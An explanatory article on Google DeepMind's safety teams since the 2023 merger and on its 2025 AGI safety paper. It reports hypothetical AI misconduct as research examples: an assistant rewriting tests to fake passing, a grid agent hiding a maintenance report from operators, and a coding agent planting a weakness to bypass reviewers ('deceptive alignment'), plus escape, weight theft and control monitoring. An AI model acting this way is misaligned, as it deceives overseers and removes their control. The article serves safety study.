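# Google DeepMind's safety and responsibility teams since the merger with Google Brain

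## The merger of DeepMind and Google Brain, and where their safety groups went

Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory and develops its Gemini models. Google created it in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London laboratory it owned, with Google Brain, a team in its research division. DeepMind and other parts of Google had teams working on AI safety, and within a year of the merger the company had regrouped many of these people.

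Public information about these groups comes from executives' memos, press reports and the teams' own posts, which are often written to recruit staff. These sources don't provide a complete organizational chart, and the teams often change their names, so a statement about who reports to whom may soon be out of date.

### DeepMind, Google Brain and Google Research

DeepMind was founded in 2010 to build general AI systems, and Google DeepMind describes its early approach as a mixture of machine learning, neuroscience, engineering and mathematics. Google bought the company in 2014, and co-founder Demis Hassabis stayed on as chief executive (SiliconANGLE, *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups*, 2023). Its best-known systems are AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The founders spoke early on about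 artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, and about the need to make it safe. Rohin Shah, one of the leaders of DeepMind's safety research, dates its first AGI safety team to 2016. He also writes that an interest in the subject did not help a company's prospects in 2010, and takes this as evidence that the founders were sincere (*AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, 2025).

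Google Brain was a deep-learning team in Google Research, co-founded by the engineer Jeff Dean and others. Its researchers created word2vec, a method for representing words as lists of numbers, and TensorFlow, a widely used software library for training neural networks. They also played a large part in developing the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Brain was much closer to Google's products than DeepMind was, both in its position within the company and in the tools it built.

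Google Research, the larger division to which Brain had belonged, continued without it after the merger. Its subjects include algorithms, privacy, quantum computing, health and climate. Its group for "responsible AI", a phrase that at Google covers fairness, transparency and the social effects of AI, also stayed in the division.

### Three kinds of safety work

People use "AI safety" for several sorts of work that have little in common from day to day.

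Misalignment means that an AI system knowingly acts against what its developer intended. For example, a programmer might ask an assistant to fix a faulty program, and the assistant might rewrite the tests so that the program appears to pass, even though its notes show that it understood the request. If it had misread the request, that would be a mistake instead, with a different remedy. Researchers who work on misalignment study how training shapes a model's aims, how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do, and how to interpret a network's internal workings. Much of this research concerns systems that do not exist yet. The most serious worry is that a very capable misaligned system could permanently escape human control, which is a large part of what researchers mean by existential risk from AI.

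Work on dangerous capabilities examines what a model can do, regardless of its aims. Testers might give a model a practice computer network to break into and record how far it gets. A perfectly obedient model can score high on such a test, in which case the danger comes from whoever gives it orders. In October 2023 Google DeepMind (2023) told the British government that it was developing evaluations in four areas: biosecurity, persuasion and manipulation, cybersecurity, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep going without human help. Its tests of language models already in use covered content safety, fairness and inclusion.

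Current products can cause harm without having hidden aims or unusual abilities. Croak (2023), in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*, gives the example of a filter for toxic comments that may treat "I am a man" and "I am a lesbian" differently, although neither sentence is toxic. Staff who deal with such faults measure how a product behaves for different groups of users, correct the training data or the model, and review new features before launch. They have an advantage over colleagues who work on misalignment because they can study an existing product and learn about its faults from users' complaints.

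In 2023, the teams described their own jobs roughly according to the division above. DeepMind later adopted a finer one in a 2025 paper, which sorts risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

### DeepMind's groups before the merger

In 2022 DeepMind's AGI safety teams included Alignment and Scalable Alignment, and both were hiring. Very roughly, the Alignment Team was meant to come up with approaches, and the Scalable Alignment Team was meant to make them work on the largest models.

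The Alignment Team defined the problem it worked on as a system that knowingly acts against its designers' wishes. It ran many small projects at once. A researcher could start one by persuading a manager that it would reduce existential risk about as well as the alternatives and finding enough colleagues to join. Every project needed a written "theory of change", an account of how its results would lower that risk. Projects that year included building examples of models that learn the wrong goal in training, and explaining "grokking", in which a network that has already memorised its training data suddenly learns to handle new cases. The team relied mostly on argument to judge whether a technique would scale, accepting less useful feedback from reality in return for speed.

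Scalable Alignment had fewer and bigger projects, nearly all on large language models. Its starting point was that developers train such models on human judgements and that human judgements are unreliable. A rater may miss a subtle factual error, or approve a good answer that the model reached by bad reasoning. Even a model that reasons well in training may fail in a new situation. The team's plan had three parts:

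- help for the human supervisor, from experts and from the models themselves
- explanations that match the model's real reasoning
- "red teaming", that is, deliberate attempts to provoke failures that do not occur in normal use

The team argued that none of these would be enough alone. Without faithful explanations, a model could decide first and make up its reasons afterwards, even if the supervisor had help. A supervisor with faithful explanations but no help might face terabytes of reasoning that nobody could read. Without red teaming, both would miss rare failures. One proposal for helping the supervisor was debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer, each rewarded for winning, and a human judges. Because the method's success depends on the human judge, the team wanted cognitive scientists as well as engineers.

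Before the merger, some of DeepMind's alignment researchers were already dealing with the harms of existing models as well as distant risks. The Scalable Alignment team listed subtle biases and factual errors among the things it wanted to remove, and it worked closely with DeepMind's Ethics and Society group and its Strategy and Governance group.

DeepMind also had a procedure for reviewing its own models, headed by the Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of senior leaders. Google DeepMind wrote in October 2023 that the council had been meeting regularly for more than five years, so it began in 2018 at the latest. As the company described the procedure then, a team called Responsible Development and Innovation looked at each model that researchers proposed to build or update. If the model might pose risks, the team and the developers wrote an Ethics and Safety Assessment,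 which set out the risks, benefits and planned safeguards, and they revised it during development. The council read the assessment and the test results, then recommended whether the project should continue and on what conditions. A recommendation is weaker than a veto, but a council of this sort has influence as long as its members also run the projects.

### Google's groups before the merger

Vice-president Marian Croak led Google Research's responsible-AI group, whose full name was Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology. Google formed the group around the time it parted with Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its AI ethics researchers, and months later dismissed the other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, after a disagreement over a paper on large language models. Google disputes this account. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) reported that the company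 centralised its responsible-AI teams in February 2021. Tulsee Doshi, the group's head of product, told Tech Brew that there had been five or six such teams (*One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light*, 2022).

That May, Croak promised to double the research staff to 200. A year later, Alex Hanna, a former researcher in the group, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Hanna had by then left for the research institute that Gebru founded, so she was hardly a neutral source, but Google would not give Tech Brew any figures that could have settled the matter.

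By February 2023 the group had units for sociotechnical research, human-computer interaction, foundational machine learning and AI for social good, among others, according to a slide in *Responsible AI for Generative Models* (Meier-Hellstern, 2023). *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Smith-Loud, 2023) introduced one of the group's smaller teams, the Impact Lab, which examined the socioeconomic and human-rights effects of AI. Another, Technology, AI, Society and Culture, published a description of itself on 19 April 2023, the day before the merger.

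Most of the group's work concerned products already in use or close to it. In her review of 2022, Croak reported that a technique from the group's research had cut unexpected shocking results in Google Search by 30 per cent. Staff also released a ten-shade scale of skin tones for testing image software, and wrote "model cards", short documents on a model's proper uses and limits, for large models such as PaLM, a forerunner of Gemini. Some of the group's research was close to what alignment researchers study, including work on robustness, which is whether a model still behaves well in situations unlike its training, and on interpretability, including ways to trace a language model's behaviour back to its training data. Croak described the purpose as mainly to find faults and biases in models, and did not mention AGI.

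Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the group, told Tech Brew that Search, Ads and YouTube were outside the research division and did not have to ask the group for reviews. If his colleagues could not persuade a product team that ethics would improve its product, the team went ahead without them. Lemoine said Google had just put him on leave, which might affect his view, but he also thought the company was "heading in the right direction" and named YouTube and Safe Search as teams that did ask for reviews.

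Croak's group did research on responsible AI, while a separate group, Responsible Innovation, reviewed projects against Google's AI Principles, a list of aims and forbidden uses that the company published in 2018. Jen Gennai founded and led Responsible Innovation. She and Croak signed a joint report in January 2023 under separate job titles (Croak and Gennai 2023, *Responsible AI*).

The number of people in Brain itself who worked on robustness, interpretability or fairness is much harder to establish. Croak organized her review by theme and credited the whole Responsible AI community, without saying which researchers, if any, worked in Brain.

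### The announcements of April 2023

Google announced the merger on 20 April 2023 in two messages to staff, which it also published. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, wrote the main one. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the new unit as a way to build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Hassabis would run Google DeepMind, and Dean would become chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research. Dean's first big project would be a series of powerful models able to handle several kinds of data, which became Gemini.

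Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, wrote to his own staff in a similar vein. Building general AI "safely and responsibly", he argued, meant solving very hard scientific and engineering problems, and for that the organisation needed greater speed and simpler decisions. A sceptic would say that speed and safety usually pull apart, and Hassabis did not explain why they should go together here. He also announced a Scientific Board under the research head Koray Kavukcuoglu. Its job was to oversee the progress and direction of research, so it was no substitute for a safety council. (Both men's roles changed again in August 2026, as Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, told employees.)

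Neither message named a safety team or mentioned DeepMind's alignment researchers, review council or ethics staff. Hassabis told employees only that they would get clarity about their own teams as soon as possible. A commenter on *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether the merger would neuter DeepMind's safety team or put its people to work on making chatbots polite.

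In his message, Pichai listed responsible AI among the subjects that would stay in Google Research, which would now report to James Manyika, a senior vice-president who already ran Google's Technology and Society teams. For the next twelve months, the people who built Google's largest models answered to Hassabis, while Croak's researchers answered to Manyika in another division. The merger had moved her group further from the people building the models, since Brain had been in the same division.

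### The reorganisations of early 2024

The next changes came close together, in the months after Google released Gemini.

Early in 2024 Google broke up Responsible Innovation. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that Gennai left, that 90 per cent of her team moved to Trust and Safety, the department that enforces Google's rules on content and abuse, and that employees doubted whether the company could still keep its promises on responsible AI. Pichai broadly confirmed the change in an April 2024 memo to staff, writing that Google had "recently moved" other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety and was investing more in testing there, though he did not name the teams. Trust and Safety belonged to Google's Global Affairs division, so the staff who had checked projects against the AI Principles now worked alongside the company's policy staff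 and were organisationally distant from the researchers.

In February 2024 Google DeepMind announced the AI Safety and Alignment organisation, which combined existing teams with new hires. It was led by Anca Dragan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had worked on safety at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. Dragan told TechCrunch that the aim was for models to understand human preferences and values better, "to know what they don't know", and to withstand attacks. TechCrunch wrote that her Waymo work might prompt scepticism, given the cars' recent record, as might her decision to split her time between DeepMind and Berkeley.

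The new organisation was to work on both Google's current products and far more advanced systems. Innovation Village reported that its near-term work included preventing misleading medical advice, protecting children and keeping models from amplifying bias. Google did not say how many people it would hire. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* reported that there would also be a new AGI safety team alongside the Scalable Alignment team in London, and compared the plan to a similar division at OpenAI. But by Shah's count DeepMind had already had an AGI safety team for eight years, and the Alignment Team had been hiring for the same kind of work in 2022. The announcement may have meant extra staff, an old team under a new name, or both. Either way, one person was now responsible for both the long-term research and the safeguards in Gemini.

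DeepMind also lost safety staff around this time. In the same month, the British government's AI Safety Institute announced that it had recruited Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind (UKTN, 2024).

In April 2024, a year after the merger, Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He also moved the remaining teams that built models from Research to DeepMind, and said that Google was standardising the requirements that AI features must meet before launch. Reuters' *Google consolidates its DeepMind and Research teams amid AI push* mentioned as background that Google had recently suspended a Gemini feature after it produced inaccurate pictures of historical scenes. Pichai did not give this as a reason for the move, but he wrote that Google must be best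 in class at releasing accurate and trustworthy products.

The move dealt with one of the group's two earlier problems. Its researchers now shared a division with the people who trained Gemini and could hope to shape a model before it reached a product. The other problem, which Lemoine had described, was that product teams could ignore the researchers. Pichai promised "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level", but he did not write that product teams would have to act on the researchers' advice. If any of the changes helped with this, it was probably the common launch requirements, which do not depend on researchers persuading product teams.

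### The chart of August 2024

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (August 2024) is the fullest public description of Dragan's organisation. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan wrote it from inside the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), which they called the main team at Google DeepMind for technical work on existential risk. ASAT is one team within the similarly named AI Safety and Alignment organisation.

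| Group, August 2024 | Place | Work, as Shah and colleagues describe it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Alignment | Half of ASAT | Misalignment research, with subteams for interpretability and for the supervision of systems that outperform people |
| Frontier Safety | Half of ASAT | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what must follow |
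| Gemini Safety | Beside ASAT | Safety training for the current Gemini models |
| Voices of All in Alignment | Beside ASAT | Alignment techniques that allow for a plurality of values and viewpoints |

Dragan led the whole organisation. ASAT's leaders were Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, and its executive sponsor was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Having such a senior sponsor matters in a company as large as Google, because much of the team's work depended on getting other departments to agree. Shah recalled in 2025 that publishing the Frontier Safety Framework took long rounds of talks with people across the company, and he thought it could not have happened if they had not taken the subject seriously.

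ASAT's two halves had between 30 and 50 people in August 2024, depending on where one draws the boundary, not counting colleagues who worked on present-day safety or on resistance to attacks. Shah and colleagues reported that the team grew by 39 per cent in 2023 and by a further 37 per cent in 2024 up to that point. Together, these rates nearly double the team (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.9), so if both apply to the same set of people, it began 2023 with about 16 to 26. The merger therefore did not shrink the team, which answers part of the LessWrong reader's question. Even so, the team was at most a quarter of the 200 people Google had once promised for AI ethics research.

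The teams' responsibilities overlapped more than an organization chart suggests. Frontier Safety had worked mostly on misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, but it was beginning to look at misalignment too. ASAT drew no sharp boundary between its own research and Gemini Safety's, and several projects could have belonged to either team. But ASAT resisted becoming a team for day-to-day safety practice. Its members thought that most of the work needed to make a current model safe had little bearing on misalignment, and that concentrating on it might slow their research about tenfold. Some practical work was still worth doing, because it revealed problems that nobody had thought of and because the research would eventually have to go into real products.

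The researchers who arrived from Google Research that April do not appear under any of these names. Shah and colleagues say that ASAT wrote about the ethics of AI assistants and about persuasion with "our Ethics and Responsibility teams". This suggests that the newcomers joined DeepMind's responsibility staff rather than Dragan's organisation, though the post does not confirm this. If so, the 2024 reorganisation brought the different kinds of safety work into one laboratory but kept them in separate teams.

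### What Brain contributed to the safety team

Shah wrote in February 2025 that ASAT had "evolved out of the Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams", both of which were DeepMind teams. By this account, the merged laboratory's main group for technical work on existential risk came only from DeepMind's side of the merger.

The claim holds up well for the alignment half of the team. Debate was Scalable Alignment's leading example in 2022, and ASAT was still running experiments on it in 2024. The Alignment Team wanted to explain grokking in 2022, and by August 2024 ASAT had published an explanation and decided to stop working on the subject. Shah worked on the Alignment Team before he helped lead ASAT. The claim fits the Frontier Safety half less well, because neither of the older teams had described testing for dangerous capabilities as part of its work when it was hiring. Dafoe, one of ASAT's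 leaders, also had a team that worked on AI governance, which may be another origin of ASAT, though that team was also at DeepMind.

ASAT has described itself at length three times since the merger, in August 2024, in February 2025 and in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), and none of these posts mentions Brain. This is only weak evidence that nobody from Brain joined ASAT, because the posts trace the history of teams and do not say where individual members worked before. By the estimate above, ASAT grew by about six to ten people in 2023, the year of the merger, and a few of them could easily have come from Brain.

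Brain's contribution to what the team worked on is much easier to see. Pichai credited the merger with speeding up Gemini, and Frontier Safety tests the Gemini models. ASAT also relies on Google's computing tools and chips, which Shah said make easy things harder than they should be but make otherwise impossible things possible. Shah and Farquhar said that by July 2026 Frontier Safety had spread to many teams across Google, so people who once worked in Brain may well be working on it by now. Former Brain staff may also work in Gemini Safety, since it trains a model that grew out of both laboratories, but Shah and colleagues describe only that team's task, not where its staff came from.

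## The 2025 paper that sorts risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks

In April 2025, two years after the merger, Google DeepMind published a long paper on how it hopes to prevent the worst harms from AGI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) divides the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and sets out technical plans only for misuse and misalignment.

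The paper's thirty authors include Rohin Shah, who is listed first, ASAT's other leaders from August 2024, and its sponsor, Shane Legg. They call their approach a research agenda with many open problems, so it doesn't bind Google the way a company policy might. The paper is still the closest thing the company has to a public alignment plan. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists it as Google DeepMind's alignment agenda and lists none for OpenAI.

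### What counts as severe harm

The paper covers only severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". It doesn't set an exact threshold. A fatal self-driving car crash falls below it, because cars with human drivers crash fatally all the time, while the permanent destruction of humanity is clearly above it. Shah and colleagues write that society should decide the cases in between. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that a threshold this vague would fail in a law but was fine in this paper.

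For most risks, Shah and colleagues recommend releasing a technology in stages, watching for harm and then fixing what went wrong. But this approach is unsuitable for harms from which humanity might not recover. They give the example of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by calculation. However, precautions designed before there is much evidence may turn out to be useless or even harmful. Shah and colleagues therefore propose working now on dangers that could follow from foreseeable improvements in AI, and postponing work on more speculative ones.

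"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" considers a system that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It calls this "Exceptional AGI", a more demanding standard than most definitions of AGI. The approach covers chatbots, agents that act on a user's behalf, and systems with ideas that people can't easily follow. It leaves for later any new dangers from superintelligence, and also "goal drift", in which a model's aims change as it learns during use. In 2025 the paper treated goal drift as some way off because models were still poor at learning new skills on the fly. Zvi Mowshowitz suspected that this was already wrong.

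### Assumptions about AI progress

The plan rests on five assumptions. One is that developers will keep building AI by current methods, in which systems learn from ever more data and computing power. If those methods stopped producing progress, much of the research would no longer be relevant, but most of the danger would be gone too. Shah and colleagues say they would have to rethink their approach if an entirely new method replaced the current ones.

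"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" also assumes that AI will keep improving past human level. People would then struggle to judge its work, so the plan uses AI systems to help supervise other AI systems. The paper treats the timing as uncertain but finds it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030, so it favors safeguards that a company could add quickly to its existing training methods. Fortune (2025) reported similar forecasts from two of DeepMind's founders. Legg's median forecast for AGI was 2028, and Demis Hassabis expected it in five to ten years.

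The fourth assumption is that progress might accelerate sharply once AI systems do AI research. The authors examine this with a growth model from economics. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the effort that goes into research. The proportional growth rate of A is θA^(−β)I^λ, where λ measures how much extra effort helps, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and θ is a constant. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power c, then effort rises with efficiency, so that I = cA and

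dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(1 + λ − β).

When the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, and growth runs away. Shah and colleagues cite estimates of r by Erdil and colleagues (2024). The estimate for computer chess, which has the best data, is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. That is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, so it doesn't rule out runaway growth. In several other fields the median estimate is above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes growth look too fast, and holds the stock of computers fixed, which makes it look too slow. Shah and colleagues conclude only that runaway growth is plausible.

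The approach depends most on the last assumption, "approximate continuity", which is that general abilities won't jump by a large amount without a large increase in computing power, data or research effort. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, because AI systems doing research might supply a huge amount of effort in a few months. The assumption also allows for surprises, as long as they are fairly small, rare and limited to narrow skills. If the assumption is right, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of models and correct them before the next, and they don't need safeguards today that would work against an arbitrarily capable system.

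Shah and colleagues offer a fair amount of evidence for continuity. Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, and researchers can predict scores on broad AI tests reasonably well from the computing power used in training. In the literature, they found only a few tasks on which models had leapt from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct. Two examples are GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test chosen to trip up language models, and in both cases training compute had risen about tenfold or more. But the predictions aren't very precise. In one study they cite, forecasts across a tenfold increase in compute were off by up to 20 percentage points, so a new model could still be more capable than expected.

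### The four areas

| Area | Definition | Main source of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user intentionally instructs the AI system to do something harmful, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | A short sequence of the AI system's outputs directly causes harm that the developer did not intend, and the system did not know that it would | The real world is complex |
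| Structural risks | Harm arises from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it | Incentives, culture and so on |

The paper sorts risks mainly by who intended the harm and whether the AI system knew about it. A case is misuse if the user intended harm. It is misalignment if the user meant no harm but the system knowingly acted against its developer's wishes. If nobody intended the harm and the system didn't know of it, the case is a mistake when a few outputs did the damage, and a structural risk when the damage built up over a long time through the actions of many parties.

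Shah and colleagues chose these areas because each calls for different remedies. As a result, "loss of control", which many people treat as a single danger, has no area of its own. It counts as misuse if a person deliberately sets an AI system loose, misalignment if a system escapes against everyone's wishes, and a structural risk if society gradually hands over its decisions to machines.

The paper uses "know" in an unusually broad sense. A system counts as knowing why its output is harmful if the reason lies in the system or its training, even if it couldn't put the reason into words. Researchers might instead find the reason with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Shah and colleagues therefore count a loan-assessment system biased against minority groups as misaligned. They count it as a mistake when a chatbot jokes about death to someone at a funeral,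 as long as nobody told the chatbot where the user was.

This definition of misalignment covers far more than AI systems that scheme. It would include the biased comment filter from Croak's review, although Google's responsible-AI researchers, rather than DeepMind's alignment teams, had mainly handled such faults. The paper's plan wouldn't cover the filter, because the harm isn't severe.

### One burnt-out power line, four explanations

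The paper's main example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid. The agent doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it sends too much power through the line, which burns out and causes a power cut. Better records might have prevented the accident, and so might a separate program that checked the load on each line before the agent could change it.

Now suppose a saboteur steals an operator's password and orders the agent to overload the line. The agent obeys, and the same line burns out. This is misuse, and better maintenance records would not prevent it. The company needs to control who can give the agent orders, and the developer needs to train the agent to refuse dangerous ones.

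In the misalignment version of the example, there is no saboteur and the agent has read the maintenance report. Its developer rewarded it in training for meeting demand cheaply, and it learned to do so even when that damaged the equipment. It overloads the line and leaves the report out of its summary for the operators. The agent had all the information it needed, so the remedy is to correct its training and, in case that fails, to limit what it can do without approval. It would still be misaligned if it had hidden nothing, because the definition requires only that it knew it was causing harm.

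In a structural version, a dozen companies use AI agents to trade electricity over the same line. They compete on price, and over several years each trims its safety margin a little, always within the rules. One hot afternoon the line fails. Retraining one agent or replacing one manager wouldn't have prevented this, since the other eleven companies would still have overloaded the line. A regulator could have prevented it by limiting the total load, but no single AI developer could have.

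None of these power cuts would count as severe harm unless it spread much further. In a real case, investigators would have to find out which explanation was true, and the mistake and the misalignment might look identical from the outside.

### Why the plan leaves out mistakes and structural risks

Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. With no adversary trying to get round the safeguards, ordinary safety engineering should work about as well for AI errors as for human ones. Where attackers are a concern, defences that can stop them should also stop accidents. Developers are already trying to make their systems more capable, which should reduce the number of mistakes.

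The paper makes two exceptions. An AI system doing scientific research might invent something dangerous without realising it, and armed forces might use unreliable systems because they fear falling behind a rival. The paper recommends keeping AI out of situations where a few wrong actions could be catastrophic, checking actions before a system carries them out, and extending the use of AI in stages, as the makers of self-driving cars do.

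"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" leaves out structural risks because each may need its own solution, often new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't create alone. The paper calls these risks "a much bigger category" and doesn't claim that they are unlikely. Its examples include AI companions that crowd out human relationships, surveillance that helps a dictatorship to last, and a gradual transfer of political and economic power to machines. According to the paper, alignment research should help a little, because governments could set rules in fairly loose language if developers knew how to train models to follow them.

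The four categories are a sensible way to divide the work, but they don't show how much danger would remain if the technical plan succeeded. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" acknowledges this limit with regard to governance, which it describes as "equally if not more important" than the technical side.

### The plan for misuse

The plan for misuse begins with assessing what a model can do. Researchers work out how an attacker might cause severe harm and what help the attacker would need. They then set a threshold at which the model would be able to give significant help, and run dangerous-capability evaluations to see how close the model is to it. The evaluations include multiple-choice questions, practical tasks for an AI agent, and tests of how far people get with a difficult job when the model helps them.

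These tests measure dangerous abilities only indirectly. Nobody can ask an amateur to build a biological weapon, so testers might check whether a model helps people pass an exam on the relevant methods. Testers also have to bring out a model's full ability, because a careless tester could easily judge a capable model harmless. Shah and colleagues cite work in which researchers raised a model's score on a cybersecurity test by up to twenty times, partly by giving it tools and letting it reason in steps.

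A model that is clearly not capable enough to help someone cause serious harm needs no special safeguards. Otherwise, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use and, where necessary, limits the dangerous abilities to approved users. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief could train the refusals away. Removing the dangerous knowledge would be better, but nobody had found a reliable way to do this when the paper came out. The plan also includes using AI to strengthen society's defences, for instance by repairing weaknesses in the software that runs critical infrastructure.

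A red team then tries to break the safeguards. Real attackers may put in much more effort, so the developer gives the red team some advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences. Google puts this plan into practice through its Frontier Safety Framework. The plan's success depends partly on other companies, since an attacker blocked by Google can switch to a less careful developer's model.

### The plan for misalignment

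Shah and colleagues trace misalignment to two faults in training. The first, specification gaming, occurs when the developer rewards the wrong behaviour. The second, goal misgeneralisation, occurs when the rewards fit several possible goals and the model learns one that the developer didn't intend.

The researchers worry most about a case that combines both faults. In their example, an assistant that writes software earns a reward whenever its work goes into use. It learns to get code accepted rather than to write good code, and takes shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice. Later, when the developers trust it with more permissions, it plants a weakness that lets it bypass the reviewers. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" uses the term "deceptive alignment" for this kind of case, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows people don't want and deliberately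 takes power away from them to achieve it.

In 2025 Shah and his co-authors thought that flawed rewards were common and that future models would very likely be able to plan in this way. They were least sure whether training would give a model harmful long-term goals, and put the chance between "very unlikely" and "plausible", depending on the circumstances. Shah has since told Robert Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that catastrophic misalignment happens by default. On this view, the plan makes sense as a precaution against a serious possibility, even for people who don't think disaster is likely.

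The main defence is to train a model with the right aims. This requires someone to judge the model's work, which becomes difficult once it knows more than its supervisors. "Amplified oversight" is meant to produce judgements as good as those of a person who understood all the model's reasons and had unlimited time to consider them. One proposed method is a debate between two copies of the same model. DeepMind's researchers were already working on debate before the merger. The developer then uses these judgements in training and looks for unusual situations in which the model still behaves badly, so that the training can cover those too.

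If this fails and the model is misaligned, a second set of safeguards should limit the damage. The developer treats the model like an employee who might be disloyal, restricting its access and monitoring its work. Research on how models work internally could strengthen both defences, but Shah and colleagues didn't think it was mature enough yet to show whether a model that seemed aligned really was. For the models of the time, they thought a developer could simply argue that a model was too weak to cause severe harm even if it tried, but warned that this argument might soon no longer hold.

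### Cases that cross the boundaries

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" says that its four areas are "not a categorization", since they overlap and leave some risks out. For instance, a misaligned system might ask a criminal to help it steal its own weights, which would be both misalignment and misuse. The paper suggests using the safeguards for both areas in such cases, and leaves it to later research whether combinations need safeguards of their own.

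Zvi calls the scheme "a taxonomy of fault" because it sorts harms by who is to blame, and he points out that some harms are nobody's fault. For example, someone might hand over more and more decisions to an AI assistant that always gives good advice, and end up unable to run their own life. The paper would classify this as a structural risk, but it defines structural risks as involving several parties, and here there may be only one person and one assistant.

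He also thinks the scheme neglects human error, where the AI system does what a well-meaning user asks and the user is wrong. This gap looks smaller than he suggests. If a grid operator wrongly believes that a line is sound and the agent has no evidence to the contrary, the case fits the paper's definition of a mistake. It is harder to classify if the agent has evidence that the line is faulty and follows the instruction anyway.

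A more serious gap is harm that the developer intends. It doesn't seem to count as misuse or misalignment, since both involve harm against the developer's intent. Zvi raises a version of this problem when he notes that designers might aim for the wrong thing, by accident or on purpose, and that it's unclear where this would fit. The omission is perhaps unsurprising in a paper by a developer, but it matters to anyone applying the four areas to the whole industry.

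The boundary between misalignment and mistakes is also hard to describe. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the paper, it called mistakes "accidents". Fortune described mistakes as failures due to flaws in design or training, but by the paper's definition, harm from flawed training is usually misalignment. Even experts may need to investigate before they can tell the two apart. ASAT now does such investigations, and Shah and Farquhar report one in which a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself had in fact received ambiguous instructions.

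### Whether the omitted areas matter more

Someone who thinks humanity is most likely to lose control gradually, through competition and convenience, will find little in the plan to prevent it. This could happen even if every model did what its developer wanted. Zvi accepts that Google can't solve such problems alone and thinks it reasonable to start with misuse and misalignment. But he adds that even if Google solved both, "We'd still be on track to lose".

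Reducing misalignment might also make misuse worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that an AI system which reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do harm. They think that alignment methods could avoid this in principle, but that many current ones plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. For example, the DeepMind researchers hope to be able to align models to "arbitrary training targets", and whoever controls the training could choose a harmful target. The DeepMind plan includes some of the remedies that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend, such as making models robust and limiting what they can do, but it leaves out governance, which the two philosophers consider especially important.

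### Whether progress will be gradual

Zvi accepts most of the paper's assumptions but calls continuity, the assumption that AI ability will improve without large sudden jumps, "scary as all hell". He thinks GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already looked like fairly sudden jumps from the outside, and he expects more of them once AI systems speed up AI research. He also argues that smooth progress in ability can have abrupt effects. If a model gets slightly better at planning, deceiving its supervisors might start to work, and its behaviour could change overnight. He wants Google to decide in advance who would stop an experiment that produced a huge leap, and what would happen next.

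Shah and colleagues anticipated part of this. They consider threshold effects the best argument against their assumption, but note that technologies often have thresholds and still rarely improve in large jumps. This addresses concerns about jumps in ability better than concerns about jumps in behaviour. The plan would probably need its second set of safeguards already in place to handle a model that became a little more capable and much more deceptive.

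Zvi points out that the paper also assumes dangerous abilities will appear first in large models from a few central developers. The paper mentions this assumption but doesn't list it with the other five. If people could get the same abilities by combining several small, easily copied systems, safeguards on any one of them would achieve little.

Critics also say the plan leaves the hardest part of alignment to future AI systems. Shah rejects this in *rohinmshah's Shortform*, a thread of his short posts. He compares using AI in alignment research to hiring staff, which helps with the work but is not itself a plan. He personally thinks the defences against misalignment could scale to superintelligence, though he expects surprises. He would rather forecast some way ahead, deal with the risks he can foresee, and repeat. In the interview quoted in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, he says the team usually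 looks between three months and five years ahead.

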